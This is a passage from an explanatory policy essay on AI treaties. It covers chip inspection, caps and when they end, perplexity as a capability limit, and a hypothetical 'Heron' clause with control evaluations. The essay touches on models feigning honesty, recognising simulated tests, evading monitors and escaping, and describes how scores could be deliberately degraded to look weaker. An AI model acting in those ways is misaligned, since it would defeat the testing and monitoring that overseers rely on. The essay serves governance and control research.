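Inspectors also have to check what the declared chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart especially favor physically limiting the connections between groups of chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code, so a state could run its existing models without revealing them.

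If a hidden project needs few chips, the remaining checks are whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence and tracking the few people who know how to build such systems. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well these would work, and tracking people raises obvious privacy problems.

Stronger AI may also help states defeat inspectors. The most serious attack on a data centre that security researchers usually plan for involves about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart think that once AI systems match human experts, a state's top-priority attack might be more like the work of 100,000 experts. Inspectors can use AI too, but they can't quickly replace chips whose security features were designed for weaker attackers. States therefore have a good reason to negotiate before AI reaches that level.

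### Two treaty proposals and how they end

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues relies on inability arguments for as long as its cap holds. To end the cap, the draft calls for the consensus on alignment methods described earlier, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single AI project that proceeds with due caution under global monitoring. The parties would then rely on a mixture of alignment and control instead of on models being weak.

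Finke examines the end of such an agreement more closely. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that states comply mostly to protect their reputations. He does not rely on a stronger arrangement that others have proposed, in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI data centres and any of them can stop the others.

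He rates seven kinds of condition for raising the cap or ending the agreement. The ratings cover accuracy, which is how well a condition tracks the real risk, and sovereignty, which is how much freedom it leaves each state.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
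| No condition (a permanent cap) | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness includes alignment research as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks and lost jobs. It is the only condition Finke rates high for accuracy, the criterion he thinks signatories would value most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Its medium rating for verifiability seems generous where the progress is in alignment, since rivals would have to agree on evidence that still can't distinguish an honest system from one pretending to be honest. The medium accuracy rating for an absence of incidents is also doubtful. Finke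 says a quiet period under a cap might reveal little about what happens without one, and a state that wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

An expert council could judge whether preparedness is sufficient, but governments may not accept its verdict. One government might care most about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and either might be more willing to take risks than the council. Finke suggests narrower questions whose answers are harder to dispute. For example, the cap might rise once someone builds a model above a certain level whose outputs researchers can fully explain from a complete list of the concepts it uses. It might also rise after a mathematical proof that a system won't produce harmful output, though he notes that many developers consider such proofs infeasible.

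He recommends setting the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

He bases the four-month notice period on the case of a state outside the treaty that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond. In a sample of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten had a longer notice period. The treaty should keep inspectors in place until the notice expires, because a state that has announced its departure has the most reason to stop complying early.

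One weakness of the five-year term is that algorithms may improve a lot before it ends. If they improved threefold a year and the limit on training computation stayed fixed, the largest legal run after five years would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. At 2.2 times a year, the low estimate for small runs, the figure would be about 50. Unless the limit fell on a schedule in the meantime, the organisation would be writing conditions for systems far stronger than those the parties had in mind when they signed.

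The other weakness is that the cap expires by default, so a state that wants it to end can refuse every condition and then refuse the extension. If the cap instead continued until the parties agreed on conditions, a state that wanted to keep it could refuse every condition too. A permanent cap would be hard to negotiate, so a reasonable compromise might be to continue the cap for a few more years while each state keeps its right to withdraw.

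Finke looked at eight earlier agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once its purpose had been achieved. In practice, individual states left. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, though many members don't recognise its withdrawal. AI negotiators would therefore have little precedent for writing such criteria, and their text should say who decides whether a withdrawal is valid.

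### OpenAI's proposal for limits that can rise

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), described earlier, combines limits on superintelligence with safeguards that developers must show before each capability threshold. It would let the limits rise as people become more capable and as alignment methods improve. Sam Altman, who wrote it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls this "a high-level idea" in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* and says that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the near term.

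OpenAI's claim that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system matters for any treaty based on certification. Even if such a system wanted people to stay in control and helped them do so, they could correct it only if they could tell when it needed correcting. If nobody understands its plans, a human who approves them is only accepting whatever the system proposes. The claim is most convincing as a point about checking, because past some level of capability nobody could confirm that a system was aligned even if it was. A treaty that followed OpenAI would keep an upper limit even after the parties had accepted a method of certifying alignment.

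The limits are meant to be relative to human ability, which is hard to define. If AI tools make people more capable, the limits might rise automatically with each new generation of tools. Negotiators would have to decide whether the comparison is with a person working alone.

#### Perplexity as a yardstick

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for basing the thresholds on perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most methods of building AI draw out an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of text.

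Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the text, so lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI calls the same quantity cross-entropy loss. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, a score of *L* means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻ᴸ. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI saw at each level.

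| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. He also expects AI to contribute to major advances in training as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit that nobody crosses until people get better at understanding and monitoring AI. That progress might be a new method of monitoring to replace reading a model's written reasoning, because he expects written reasoning to become less reliable. Evidence that supports a control argument would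 thus lift the first limit, before anyone has to prove alignment.

Unlike a limit on training computation, a limit on perplexity stays effective as algorithms improve, because it restricts the score itself, which better algorithms lower. Developers already track perplexity throughout training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

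The score doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining, however. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though nearly three years separate them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI had already started treating one of its predecessors as a possible help to makers of biological weapons. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will bring larger gains in ability.

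Scores from different companies also aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. If a system split the same text into 30% more tokens than GPT-4 but predicted it equally well, its score would be 0.91 ÷ 1.3, or 0.70, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Scoring per character instead of per token would fix most of this.

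PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki doesn't name a first limit or a date. The later statement doesn't specify who would enforce a limit or what role governments would have. Outsiders can't check the published scores because the test text comes from OpenAI's internal code. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither the essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to the proposal.

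A treaty could address secrecy by having each state write half of a new test text, keep it secret until the test, and then run the other side's model on it in an enclave that reports only the score. This would expose less than almost any other test of a model. Inspectors would still have to guard against cheating, because a developer under a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. If the developer secretly mixed 10% random guessing into every prediction, the score, where higher is worse, would rise by about 0.105, so a model at 0.69 would appear to be at about 0.80. To prevent this, inspectors need to run the original weights with approved code.

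Perplexity also doesn't measure how much smarter than people a system is, which is what OpenAI's first principle restricts. People don't assign probabilities to each piece of a computer program, so no perplexity score marks the point at which a model equals a person. Negotiators could still use perplexity to decide when to stop and run other tests.

### Where governments stand

No government has accepted any of these standards in a binding international agreement. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"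 (The Express Tribune, September 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

If one government learns that a system has escaped, it can use an incident channel to warn its rival before the rival mistakes the system's activity for a deliberate attack. But reporting an accident does not require either side to show that its systems are safe. If the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident and also reported attempts that safeguards blocked, each would get regular evidence about the other's controls.

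Britain has reportedly pushed for a compact among the G20, which would bring in countries that might host a hidden data centre and others that could supply neutral inspectors. But a larger group is more likely to settle for general principles, so detailed rules on evidence will probably have to come from the United States and China, whose developers are the furthest ahead.

Within the United States, people disagree about whether an international deal is needed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He wants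 the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

The disagreement depends on how long it will take to make alignment evidence good enough. If it takes a year or two, one country might use its lead to wait. If it takes longer, a country that waits alone will lose its lead before the evidence is good enough.

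Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a stricter rule than any of the companies do. Their bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In Finke's terms, this is a cap with no relaxation condition. It would avoid arguments about alignment evidence, but only if the law could define superintelligence in a way developers couldn't evade. It would bind only developers under American law unless other countries adopted the same ban.

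### One model under a draft clause

A hypothetical case shows how the arguments could follow one another in a treaty. The numbers are placeholders. The clause concerns serious cyberattacks that a system carries out without human help:

1. **Threshold.** "A developer may run a system only while the panel accepts evidence that it cannot complete attacks that take a skilled person 40 hours, or that the controls in paragraph 4 would prevent it from causing harm."
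2. **Inability.** "The panel accepts inability if joint testers, after training the system on worked examples, find that twice its measured ability is below 40 hours. The developer may then sell access to the system but may not publish its weights."
3. **Lapse.** "The certificate ends on the date calculated from that result and a doubling time of four months. If someone finds a better method of using the system, testers measure it again and recalculate the date."
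4. **Replacement.** "After a lapse, the panel may accept a control argument for named sites and uses, for up to 90 days at a time. Evidence of alignment may support this argument but may not replace it."
5. **Decision.** "Each of the two leading states names two members of the panel, and the other parties name three. Approval needs five votes, including at least one from each leading state. A vote against counts only if the member names a failed test or missing evidence."
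6. **Default.** "If the panel accepts no argument, the developer stops running the system and inspectors seal its weights at a declared site."

The ban on publishing weights exists because no one could enforce a lapse on a model that anyone can download. Companies that publish their models would object, and the parties might allow publication of systems very far below the threshold.

Suppose a company in State A submits a model called Heron. On 1 March the testers, half of them from State B, find that it can complete tasks of up to 8 hours. Doubling that to allow for hidden ability gives 16 hours, which is 1.3 doublings below 40 hours. The panel approves Heron until 9 August.

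On 10 June a university team publishes new tools that let Heron manage 16-hour tasks. Twice that is 32 hours, still below the threshold, but the argument now expires earlier, on 19 July, which leaves the company under six weeks to prepare another. Early in July the testers try again with more expert help, and Heron manages 22-hour tasks. Twice that is 44 hours, which is above the threshold, so the testers can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, though nobody has seen Heron complete a 40-hour attack.

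The company could dispute the factor of two for hidden ability. With a factor of 1.5, Heron would pass with 33 hours and keep its certificate for about another month. But the clause fixes the factor in advance, so the dispute would go to a meeting of the parties and couldn't delay the lapse.

State A then proposes a control argument. The company will stop selling Heron and use it only for its own research at two data centres, where inspectors from both states observe the monitoring. Outside experts play the part of the model and try to break out, and the controls stop them well before they could do harm. On 19 July the panel approves the proposal for 90 days. State B's members vote for it only after State A agrees to let them choose some of the attackers.

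By October the company wants a renewal. Inspectors plant misbehaving versions of Heron among the real ones, and the monitors catch 45 out of 100, when the company's plan promised 80. The company replies that Heron itself has completed 60,000 simulated tasks without a serious violation. That result is still consistent with a violation rate of 1 in 20,000, and Heron might recognise the simulations. In any case, paragraph 4 doesn't let good behaviour make up for failed monitoring. The panel refuses, and on 17 October the company shuts Heron down and the inspectors seal its weights.

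Customers have meanwhile gone back to the company's previous model. Testers measured that model at 4 hours on 1 February, so its certificate runs until 10 November. A finished model improves slowly, and testers now measure this one at 5 hours, so its certificate is renewed for another eight months.

State A can still repair the monitoring and apply again, or ask the parties to raise the threshold. It might also decide that Heron is too valuable to leave sealed and give four months' notice of withdrawal. The inspectors would stay and the weights would remain sealed until 17 February. After that the treaty would no longer bind State A, and State B would have to decide whether to stay in it.
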